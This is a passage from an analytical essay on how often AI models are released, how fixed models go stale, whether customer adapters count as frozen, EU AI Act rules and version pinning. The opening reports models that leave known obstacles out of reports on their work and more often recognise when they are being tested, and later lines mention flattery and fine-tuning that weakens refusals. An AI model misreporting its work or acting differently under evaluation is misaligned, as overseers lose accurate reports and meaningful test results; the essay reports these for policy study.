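Other faults were either repaired or left in the released models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both Astra and Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than before, so OpenAI adjusted their refusals. Both were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The new Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its test results less informative no matter how much time testers have.

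Jiang and colleagues want developers to have a rollback ready before each release, and to log what changed, why, who approved it and how the model's behaviour changed afterwards. They reviewed more than 20 industry-specific models and found that companies rarely make these steps routine.

### How short the frozen period has become

The table combines OpenAI's dated list of announcements with the November release and leaves out image and voice products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the most capable line and Sol as a cheaper one for everyday work.

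| Release (2026) | Date | Days since previous release | Days since previous model in the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (including Sol) | 9 July | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 | first Astra |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | 19 | 75 (Sol) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | 27 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | 22 | 75 (Astra), 49 (Sol) |

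Releases come 26 days apart on average, but any one model changes less often than that. A customer using Astra had the same version for 75 days. Anthropic released new versions of Opus at a similar pace a little earlier, in November 2025, February 2026 and April 2026.

One round of development can also produce several separately named models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes training those two models with methods similar to Astra's. GPT-6.1 Sol came out seven days after GPT-6 Sol, which is hardly enough time to collect data, train a model and test it, so work on GPT-6.1 Sol must have begun before GPT-6 Sol was released.

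### What a fixed model loses with age

The best-known figure on model ageing comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which found that performance decayed over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs. The study tested four classical kinds of model, such as linear regression and a simple neural network, but no language models. Its 32 datasets covered flight delays, share prices, hospital waiting times and the weather in Basel.

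They simulated 20,000 deployments. In each, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from a later date. They measured ageing as

E(t) = (mean squared error t days after training) / (mean squared error at training)

so a value of 2 means that the error has doubled. Some models stayed accurate for years. Others worked for a year and then failed abruptly, even though the researchers had chosen datasets without sudden changes. On one dataset the neural network broke down while the linear model stayed accurate.

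The 91% includes every combination that got worse, even those that remained useful. It is good evidence that a company should monitor a fixed prediction model, but weak evidence about chatbots, which can read current documents before they answer.

For language models, the clearest loss is in recall of recent facts. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, sorted by the month each became public, to find where a model's knowledge fades. It then tested whether models could state companies' quarterly earnings from memory. GPT-5.6 Sol got 87% right for results published before its knowledge began to fade and 31% for results published after the fading was complete. The drop was 47 percentage points after subtracting the change in an older model on the same questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 fell from 40% to 30%, but the older model fell almost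 as much, so the later questions were probably harder.

The same models then had to predict earnings when given the company's recent accounts and official guidance. Their errors roughly doubled in the later period, but so did the older model's, and Li and colleagues found no significant extra loss of accuracy past the model's knowledge cutoff. This suggests that a fixed model's knowledge goes out of date faster than its ability to use the facts it is given declines.

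Some apparent decay is only the loss of hindsight. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), researchers gave models forecasting questions and told them to ignore what they knew about the outcome. Forecasts were graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models scored 0.11 on questions from before their training data ended and 0.24 on later ones. Human forecasters, judged on predictions they made before the outcomes were known, scored 0.23 and 0.24 respectively. The models did better than people on the earlier questions because they remembered the answers, and they matched people on the later ones.

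*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) offers similar evidence from repairs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A coding agent more often produced repairs almost identical to the developers' own when the developers had fixed the bug before the model's training data ended.

Ageing does harm when a model judges something false because it was missing from its training data. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can spot invented citations in academic papers. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged real papers at rates 35 to 62 percentage points higher when the papers were newer than their training data. Searching a library catalogue would prevent many of these mistakes, if the model searched when it needed to.

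The size of the loss also depends on how researchers word the questions. In *Test of Time* (2025), GPT-4 did 1.0 point worse on events after its cutoff, but 2.8 points better once another model had reworded the same questions. Any single figure for how fast language models decay may therefore be unreliable.

### Average staleness

Suppose a developer stops collecting data L months before each release, and releases a new version every T months. On release day, the newest data in the model are L months old. Just before the next release, they are L + T months old. If people use the model evenly in between, the average age is

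(L + (L + T)) / 2 = L + T/2

Li and colleagues list developers' stated cutoff dates, which can be used to calculate L. Where a developer gives only a month, the table counts from the end of that month.

| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | Release | L in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5.1 |
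| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 3.2 |

These figures are rough because developers define cutoffs differently. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of its training data. Using the July date would reduce L to 2.5 months.

The next table shows average staleness for two values of L.

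| Time between releases (T) | L = 4 months | L = 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 6 months | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 months | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 month | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 hours | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With L at 4 months, releasing every two months instead of yearly halves average staleness from ten months to five. Releasing every five hours would save only one more month, while halving L would save two. GPT-6 Astra was in service for 75 days, which puts it close to the two-month row, with an average staleness of 5.4 months.

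Cursor's five-hour cycle does better than the bottom row because its training data are also only hours old. This is possible only because training and testing together fit within the cycle. A laboratory that spends months on training and testing can't get the same benefit just by releasing more often, although faster testing would shorten L.

A model trained on very recent data may still know little about recent developments. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests models on 29 versions of software libraries, all released before the training cutoffs of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models still did worse on newer versions wherever the library's commands had changed, probably because programmers hadn't yet written much code with the new commands when the training data were collected. Retraining the week after a library changes would therefore add little, and putting the library's manual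 in the model's context would probably help more.

### Cheaper updates and cheaper tests

Updating a model's knowledge may not require much training. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on web pages collected after the models' original data ended. Five got better at answering questions about later news, but the gains were modest, averaging 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores on 13 general tests changed by no more than 0.01.

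Most of the improvement came in the first third of training, so Öncel and colleagues suggest short runs repeated periodically. They attribute the lack of net forgetting mainly to overlap between the web collections. Only 30% to 40% of the addresses in each new collection were new, and the rest had appeared in earlier ones, so training on new collections unintentionally replayed old material.

A model's average accuracy can stay stable while many of its answers change. On true-or-false questions about events before Llama-3.1-8B's cutoff, 8.2% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. Its accuracy fell by just 0.3 points, although about one answer in six had changed. Some of these were probably guesses that happened to change. Still, a tester looking only at the average would miss new errors that a customer relying on those answers would notice. Testers could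 catch such changes by running both versions on the same questions and reviewing only the answers that differ, which would take much less work than reviewing everything again.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to avoid retesting altogether by approving a whole region of possible weights in advance. Let φ(θ) be the error rate of a model with weights θ on a task that the developer wants to protect, and δ the highest error rate the developer will accept. They look for the largest region S around the current weights in which

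φ(θ′) ≤ δ for every θ′ in S

In practice, S gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. To check the region, a program passes these ranges through the network, layer by layer, and calculates the worst result that any permitted combination of weights could produce. This takes at most about four times as much computing as running the model normally. The developer can then train on any data, as long as every weight that leaves its range is reset to the nearest limit. If a weight's range is 0.46 to 0.53 and training moves it to 0.60, the program resets it to 0.53.

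The guarantee holds whatever the new data contain, even if an attacker chose them. But it covers only the property that the developer measured, on inputs like those in the test sample, and it doesn't promise that the model will learn the new task. The developer also has to allow for chance in the sample. With N examples and a probability β of being wrong, the worst-case error on the sample must be below δ by at least

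√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, that margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the developer needs a worst-case error rate of 6.1% or less on the sample to guarantee a rate of at most 10%. The formula is a poor fit for rare failures because guaranteeing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 150 million examples, compared with about 30,000 using the earlier calculation for rare failures.

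Depth is a bigger obstacle because the calculated ranges get looser with every layer, so the weights in a deep network's early layers can hardly change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on a small image classifier, on the final layer of a larger one, and on a single layer that classified text using the fixed outputs of language models. None of these experiments updated a language model's own weights, so the method can't yet certify a new version of one. If it did scale up, it could let developers update models frequently under a strict release rule, but only for behaviour that somebody had thought to specify.

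### What periodic releases recover

Periodic releases can provide much of the expected benefit of continual learning when many customers need the same knowledge and skills. If thousands of programmers correct the same mistake, the next version can avoid it, and most of them can tolerate a delay of a few months. Customers who stay on an old version wait longer, however often the developer releases new ones.

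Periodic retraining doesn't work for learning one customer's job. The staleness formula also gives the average wait before a lesson reaches the weights. With L at 4 months and T at 2, something a customer teaches the model today reaches the weights in four to six months. In Patel's example, when the human video editor has six months of experience, the model would have absorbed at most her first two, and only if the developer had collected those lessons.

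The blogger nathom makes a related objection in *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, calling monthly retraining "only a bandaid". He argues that if Anthropic retrained Claude every month on successful coding sessions, the model would understand programming in general better but still wouldn't keep track of its own situation, such as what it had tried on a project and why. The distinction is sound, but notes outside the weights can record what happened on a project. His objection is therefore strongest where notes fail, as they did when Claude Code undid Patel's optimisation.

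### When testing becomes a formality

OpenAI's tests in September were more than a formality because their results could have stopped the release. The same is true of GitHub's tests, in which nearly thirty candidate models failed to replace the one in use.

A developer can release often and still run long tests by testing several versions at once. If full testing takes 30 days, monthly releases mean one version is in testing at a time, weekly releases mean about four, and releases every five hours mean 144. A fault in one version would probably also be in the later ones, so a serious finding would delay them all. Long before releases came every five hours, a company would have to replace most human testing with automated checks.

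Some faults show up only in use. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, took about three days to become clear. A company that replaces its model more frequently than that will often release the next version before it learns what was wrong with the last one. Releasing every month or two leaves time for outside testing and a trial with a small group of users. A week between releases might be enough for a small change, if testing started before the previous release. A day or less leaves time for little more than automated checks. These thresholds are a judgement based largely on one incident, and a subtler fault, such as a tendency to write insecure code, could take much longer to show up.

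For general knowledge, developers have little reason to go that fast. Releasing every two months achieves most of the possible reduction in staleness and leaves time to test each release and stop it if it fails.

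## Whether customer adapters and fine-tunes count as frozen

An adapter is a set of extra weights that can teach a model what periodic releases can't, such as how one insurer sorts its claims. The insurer trains the adapter on its own records and attaches it to a base model that other customers use unchanged. Anyone drafting a frozen-weight norm would have to decide whether the insurer's model is still frozen. The answer matters because an adapter can be anything from a minor adjustment to the equivalent of a new model.

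### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. When a list of numbers x reaches a matrix W, the computer multiplies the two and passes on the result, Wx. The usual kind of adapter comes from *LoRA* (2021), which keeps W fixed and trains two much thinner matrices, A and B, alongside it. The computer then works out

Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

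so the output is the same as if the weights were W + BA.

The rank, r, is the number of rows in A and the number of columns in B. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the adapter's size as r × (inputs + outputs), compared with inputs × outputs for W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, the adapter has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the roughly 16.8 million in W.

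Multiplying B by A gives a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so this small adapter can effectively change all 16.8 million weights, but not independently. In a two-by-two case with r = 1, if B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 4), then BA has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). All four numbers can change, but with this B the second row has to be twice the first.

A higher rank loosens that restriction. At rank 2,048 the adapter has as many numbers as W, and at rank 4,096 BA can be any matrix, including the difference between W and the weights of a completely different model. Developers choose low ranks to save money. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three.

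After training, a developer can keep the adapter as a separate plug-in or merge it into the base weights, as *DAgent* (2025) explains. Merging adds the adapter's update, BA, to the base weight matrix, W, and saves the sum as one new matrix. Apart from rounding, the merged model gives the same answers as the base model with the separate adapter, but someone who has only the merged file can't recover W.

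### One base model, many customers

Keeping the adapters separate lets one copy of the base model serve many companies. If requests from the insurer and a law firm arrive together, the server computes Wx for both in one batch, then adds BAx to each, using that company's adapter. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes 25 fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-weight model running on one chip, with each adapter loaded when a request for it came in. *S-LoRA* (2023) reports serving thousands of adapters from one machine.

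Keeping adapters separate from the base model saves a lot of storage. In an example from *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), each adapter takes up 2 gigabytes, about 1% of the base model, so 500 of them fit in one terabyte. Five hundred merged models would need about 100 terabytes. A company that serves customers this way already has a commercial reason to leave its base model alone, since changing its weights would affect every adapter trained to fit them.

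Customers have less freedom to train OpenAI's models than they used to. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a service that takes at least 10 example requests with the desired answers and updates the model's weights so that it produces similar answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer writes a grader that scores the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards higher scores. The two services cover only older models, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini.

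OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing ones can't start new training after 6 January 2027. A fine-tuned model stops working when its base model is shut down. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes it on the last permitted day can use the result for little more than a week.

In March 2026, AWS extended its fine-tuning service to 12 more open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Customers who want their own trained weights may therefore move to open models, which they can also adapt on their own machines without passing any vendor's tests.

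### Three tests for "frozen"

A norm could apply to the base file, the weights in effect or the model's behaviour. Under a file test, the base model's file must be unchanged. Under a weights test, W + BA, the numbers that produce a customer's answers, must stay the same between tested releases. Under a behaviour test, the weights can change as long as the model's answers stay within limits that testers have set.

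| | File test | Weights test | Behaviour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained once, then fixed | Passes | Passes if testers checked it with the base model | Passes if the combined model stays within the limits |
| Adapter retrained nightly | Passes | Fails unless each night's version goes through release testing | Unknown until someone tests each version |
| Fine-tune merged into the base, then fixed | Fails | Passes if testers checked the merged model | Passes if the merged model stays within the limits |
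| Adapter for each user, updated with use | Passes | Fails unless each user's new version goes through release testing | Unknown until someone tests each user's version |

The file test gives the wrong results. A model with a fixed adapter passes, but it fails once the adapter is merged into the base weights, although both versions compute the same thing. A model whose rank-4,096 adapter is retrained every night also passes, although each update could in effect replace the whole model.

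The weights test gives the same result whether an adapter is kept separate or merged into the base model. Each pairing of a base model with an adapter counts as one release. A company with one adapter for each of 500 customers therefore has 500 releases to test, but each can stay in use for months. Products that combine adapters need more testing, because four adapters can produce 16 different sets of weights, counting the base model alone.

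The behaviour test comes closest to what a customer or regulator cares about, and it might allow nightly training. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that when an owner keeps retraining a system, its expected accuracy is a property of the training recipe, because measuring one checkpoint doesn't establish the accuracy of the next. A tester could run the recipe many times and count how often the resulting model breaks a limit. For recipes like the paper's, a full audit takes minutes to hours of computing.

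By the earlier formula for rare failures, such an audit would need about 300 training runs without a failure for the tester to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs fail. At a 1% failure rate, an adapter retrained every night would still produce three or four bad versions a year. The audit also has to use data that exist at the time, so it is weak evidence of what would happen on a night when customers behave differently or somebody plants false records.

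### Where European law draws the line

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties. The European Commission (2025) interprets the Act in guidelines from July of that year. The company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced models). The Commission's rough indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

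If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

Almost no adapter comes near these thresholds. Training a model of 100 billion weights on 15 trillion word fragments, at six operations per weight per fragment, takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that is enough to train the model on another 5 trillion fragments. If the insurer retrained its adapter on 10 million fragments a night, it would need 500,000 nights, or almost 1,400 years, to reach that amount, even if regulators added all the nights together.

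The European Commission intended the threshold to be high. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and then have to document only their own changes and new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also has to assess and reduce that risk and notify the Commission.

Under the guidelines, training by the original developer never creates a new model, because all of it counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer could update its model every night, although it would have to keep its documentation current and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, control over the weights is an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the developer made the change.

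Enforcement changed more than the threshold did in 2026. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, still gave the one-third test in June. In newer answers, the Commission's AI Office says that duties may shift with how much a model is modified and who has operational control, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

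The one-third test would make a poor definition of "frozen" because it measures how much training someone did, not what the training changed. Training LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 maths problems weakened its refusals, yet took a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model. The Commission was deciding who should have a provider's duties, which is a different question from whether old test results still apply.

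Legal scholars have suggested sorting changes by technique instead. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* counts system prompts, document retrieval and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial changes, and heavier fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from feedback as substantial ones. This is easier to apply than a behaviour test, but it could miss a small fine-tune with a large effect.

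For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, EU law is closer to a behaviour test. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Learning after release is allowed if the provider described the changes in advance and they stay within the limits of its risk assessment.

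Schnurr's example is a retailer that periodically retrains its hiring software on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its accuracy across demographic groups. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. He points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment, so a vague enough plan could permit almost any update unless regulators insist on measurable limits. Schnurr wrote for a think-tank series with support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though this point is unflattering to providers.

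The high-risk rules haven't been applied yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

### Small enough to remove, large enough to matter

The best argument for a lenient rule on adapters is that mistakes are easy to undo. The insurer can detach a bad adapter or go back to last week's version. At 2 gigabytes each, a year of nightly versions takes up less than a terabyte. Testers can also compare the model with and without the adapter and attribute any difference to the adapter.

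OpenAI already tests fine-tuned models separately. When a training job finishes, the company checks the new model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. The categories don't cover insecure code, false facts or flattery, and OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations.

Removing an adapter helps only after somebody notices the fault, and even a small adapter can do a lot of damage before then. In Metales and Grabenheinrich's experiment, models absorbed most of the lies through adapters alone, so an adapter's size doesn't indicate how much testing it needs.

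### What each reading costs

Under the file test, customers would lose very little capability but also get very little protection, because everything they want the model to learn could go into adapters. The behaviour test could in principle allow every harmless update, but it would catch only the problems covered by its list of limits. GPT-4o's flattery reached users because no deployment test checked for it.

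A norm based on the weights in effect seems the most workable, if an inspector can tell which adapter is loaded. The behaviour limits could then serve as the pass mark for each new adapter. Testers would spend weeks on the base model and perhaps a few hours on an adapter, mainly checking refusals and the customer's own task. The norm would need a limit on adapter rank, so that a company couldn't deploy a new model after only the shorter test. Even so, a few hours of testing could easily miss a planted falsehood.

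This rule adds one round of testing for a fixed adapter, but it makes the insurer's nightly adapter less up to date. If the newest data are a day old when an adapter goes into service, the staleness formula gives an average age of 1.5 days with nightly releases and 16 days with monthly ones. This difference hardly matters for sorting claims under rules that change once a year, but it matters more for spotting fraud because fraudsters adapt. The insurer could, however, put newly discovered tricks in a document the model reads.

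The norm would hinder per-user adapters most. If a service had a million users and each adapter took ten minutes to test, checking all of them every night would take about 7,000 machines running around the clock. The service would probably store personal preferences as notes instead, which the norm allows. Notes work for preferences users can state, such as short answers or metric units, but less well for something like prose style, which a model might pick up from training on examples. OpenAI says it sees improvements from 50 to 100 examples, and many users could supply that many from their own writing.

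## What business customers ask for: pinned versions and stable behaviour

Many businesses already use models whose weights stay fixed for a year or more, because they pin one version until its seller retires it. Sellers recommend pinning, and some charge extra for access past a model's normal retirement. But these customers often move to a better model long before they have to, so their behaviour supports freezing weights between releases much more than freezing them for a long time.

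### Fixed names and moving names

OpenAI puts dates in many of its model names, so gpt-4o-2024-08-06 always refers to the same release. *Backward compatibility*, a copy of OpenAI's 2025 documentation, warns that the same instructions can work differently after a customer moves from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to the August one. It advises customers to pin a version and write their own tests.

Some shorter names are aliases, which the seller points at a newer version when one comes out. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said the company usually moved its aliases within a week of a release, and recommended specific versions for software in production. Anthropic's newer names are fixed even though they have no date, and its documentation corrects the mistaken assumption that they aren't.

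Not everyone follows the advice to pin. In the forum post *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a developer describes running a vehicle-search assistant for customers on one of Google's moving aliases. The developer was very happy with the model's quality but couldn't find out which version the alias pointed to.

Even customers who request a specific version don't always keep getting the same model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026, with an introductory price that was to last until the end of December. On 8 October, eight weeks after the release, it began sending all requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

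### How long a pinned version lasts

The main sellers' terms differ a good deal. The table covers models released for general use and draws on OpenAI's retirement policy, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's *Gemini deprecations*, Microsoft's lifecycle policy and AWS's *Model lifecycle*.

| Seller | Minimum life | Notice of retirement | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None stated | 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | Requests fail |
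| Anthropic | About 12 months for current models | 60 days | Requests fail |
| Google | Varies, with no date for some models | Promised, but no length given | Requests fail or go to a newer model |
| Microsoft | Usually 18 months | Date set at launch, reminder 60 days before | Most deployments move to a newer model unless the customer has refused |
| AWS | Set for each model | Usually 6 months, sometimes 45 days | Requests fail |

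These terms protect customers less than they appear to. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions on 14 January, giving three months' notice for models that seem to qualify for six. Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before a model retires, because models improve so fast that an earlier choice might be out of date.

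Microsoft's customers can choose to upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade only when their current version is retired, or never upgrade. If they never upgrade, their software stops working on the retirement date, and Microsoft grants no extensions. Its government customers usually get one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives.

The deadline also depends on where a customer buys the model. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the end date for Claude Opus 4, more than six weeks before Anthropic retired it. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, normally gives 14 days' notice. Some people who depend on a version may not have chosen it. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation service that workflows built on Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would fail after that date.

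### Why a better model can break working software

Suppose an insurer uses a model to summarise each claim in named fields, which another program reads. The insurer has adjusted its instructions until the fields come back correctly. A new model may write better summaries but leave out a field, or use its tools in a different order. According to news.baeke.info (2026), a summary of Microsoft's guidance, this can happen without crashes or a rise in error rates, so users notice the problem before monitoring detects it.

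The insurer has to test the new model on its own claims, even if the model's average score is higher. An update can correct some answers and make others worse, as Öncel and colleagues' retraining experiment showed.

Pinning postpones this work. tianpan.co's *The Ship-and-Pin Trap* (2026) argues that a team that pins a model builds up undocumented dependencies, such as tests calibrated to the model's quirks, and must deal with them all when the retirement notice arrives 12 to 15 months later. This is one engineer's opinion, but the timeline is about right. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 after a year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months.

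Regulated companies also have to show that they checked the models they use. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, which was long the standard guidance on model risk for American banks. Banks were expected to validate models before use, including those bought from vendors, monitor them afterwards and validate material changes. They could still change models, but validation made each change expensive. A bank that needs three months to validate a model can't adopt every version if the model changes every 75 days, as GPT-6 Astra did.

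Researchers want pinned versions so that others can repeat their experiments. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for a dated version of GPT-5's fast, non-reasoning model so that its behaviour won't change after results are published. The user doesn't mind if OpenAI keeps the model's built-in instructions secret, as long as they stay the same.

### Measured changes in behaviour

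The best-known study of changing model behaviour is now mainly of historical interest. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On a test of whether the model could tell if each of 500 numbers was prime, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people concluded that GPT-4 had become less intelligent.

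Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that couldn't tell primes from composites would therefore score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "composite". When they tried composite numbers, the March version mostly answered "prime" and the June version mostly answered "composite". The model's default guess had changed, and the original test couldn't show whether it had lost an ability.

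Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still found a fall, from 84% to 51%. They attributed it partly to the June version being less likely to work step by step when asked. That is also a change in behaviour, though a customer who relied on those steps would have lost something useful.

Another of their tests shows why the distinction matters less to a business. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around its code. The code itself may have been no worse, but software that ran the output directly would have stopped working.

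The study compared two named releases, so a customer who had pinned the March version would have avoided these changes until OpenAI retired it. The study is good evidence for pinning, but it does little to show that sellers secretly alter pinned models, as some customers suspect. A user in *Model comparison pages* accuses OpenAI of nearly two years of "stealth changes" to versioned models, but offers no measurements.

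More recent cases with a known cause involve the systems around the weights. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three faults in its servers had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to wrongly configured servers, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. Pinning wouldn't have helped those customers, or Claude Code users with the changes of spring 2026, so a frozen-weight norm would give businesses only part of the stability they want.

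### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Consumers can object to a new model as strongly as businesses do. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but quickly brought it back in response to a public outcry. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström regards the protest as a misguided attachment to a servile personality, though he accepts that keeping old models makes commercial sense.

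The reprieve lasted about six months. OpenAI set GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, according to gend.co's *OpenAI Retires Older GPT Models*. The company said at the time that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This probably understates demand, since GPT-4o was no longer the default and only paying customers could select it. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be half a million people.

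The protest shows that some users, though not necessarily most, value a particular model's manner more than a successor's better test scores. It is also awkward evidence for a safety argument, because OpenAI had been trying to reduce GPT-4o's flattery. Customers may want to keep a model for the same behaviour its developer wants to correct.

OpenAI gave business customers longer access to GPT-4o than it gave ChatGPT users. The August 2024 version stays available through the API until January 2027, 29 months after its release and 11 months after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

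### How quickly customers move

For its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, the investment firm Menlo Ventures asked 150 technical leaders about their use of language models. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 11% had switched suppliers, and 23% had changed nothing. A month after Claude Sonnet 4 came out, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted it, although its predecessors were still available.

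Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so its figures on enthusiasm for a new Claude model deserve some caution. The survey also counts companies, and a company can try a new model in one product while keeping an older one pinned in another. Still, the survey suggests that most customers treat pinning as a way to choose when they upgrade, and that a sizeable minority would rather not upgrade at all.

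Sellers' treatment of that minority is more revealing than customers' forum posts. In June 2026 Google listed 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. In September it said it would keep serving the 2.5 models until further notice to people who had actively used them, partly to maintain capacity for "ongoing legacy workflows". Google would have little reason to do this if nearly everyone had switched away from the models in their first 15 months.

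AWS lets customers pay to keep certain older models for a while, at a price set by the model's developer. *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a guide for engineers, gives the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from December 2025 as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice its original price. Paying double for an older and weaker model can make sense if retesting with a newer one would cost more, but AWS doesn't publish how many customers do it.

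Customers who keep a pinned model also work with older information. By the earlier staleness formula, if training data ends four months before release, a customer who adopts a model on release day and keeps it for Microsoft's full 18 months uses information that is 13 months old on average. The average is five months for a customer who switches to a newly released model every two months.

### What pinning implies for constant updates

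A seller that promises to keep each version available for a time has to run several at once. If each version lasts D days and a new one appears every T days, the number in service is about

D / T

Anthropic released a new Opus about every 60 days between November 2025 and September 2026. With each version available for 12 to 14 months, six or seven would be in service at once, and customers could choose among six in early December 2026. At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, keeping each version available for a year would mean having about 1,750 in service at once.

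Running that many versions wouldn't be practical. Häggström quotes Anthropic as saying that the cost and complexity of keeping models available are roughly proportional to the number of models. Businesses that insist on pinned versions therefore give sellers a reason to release every few weeks rather than every few hours.

Requests for pinned versions don't give sellers a reason to freeze all their models. A company could offer banks and insurers one tested version a quarter while updating the model behind its consumer app every night. A frozen-weight norm would also cover customers who don't ask for pinning. The market for pinned versions shows that a freeze of several months is commercially workable, but it won't produce a general freeze by itself.

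### Contracts that forbid training

Business customers usually also get a promise that the seller won't train on their data. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training on customers' content. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumer users whether it could train on their conversations, but the change did not apply to business accounts.

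These contracts impose the data rule, while pinning imposes something close to the release rule. Some businesses need only the data rule. A law firm, for example, might welcome a model that improves every week as long as none of the improvement comes from its clients' files.

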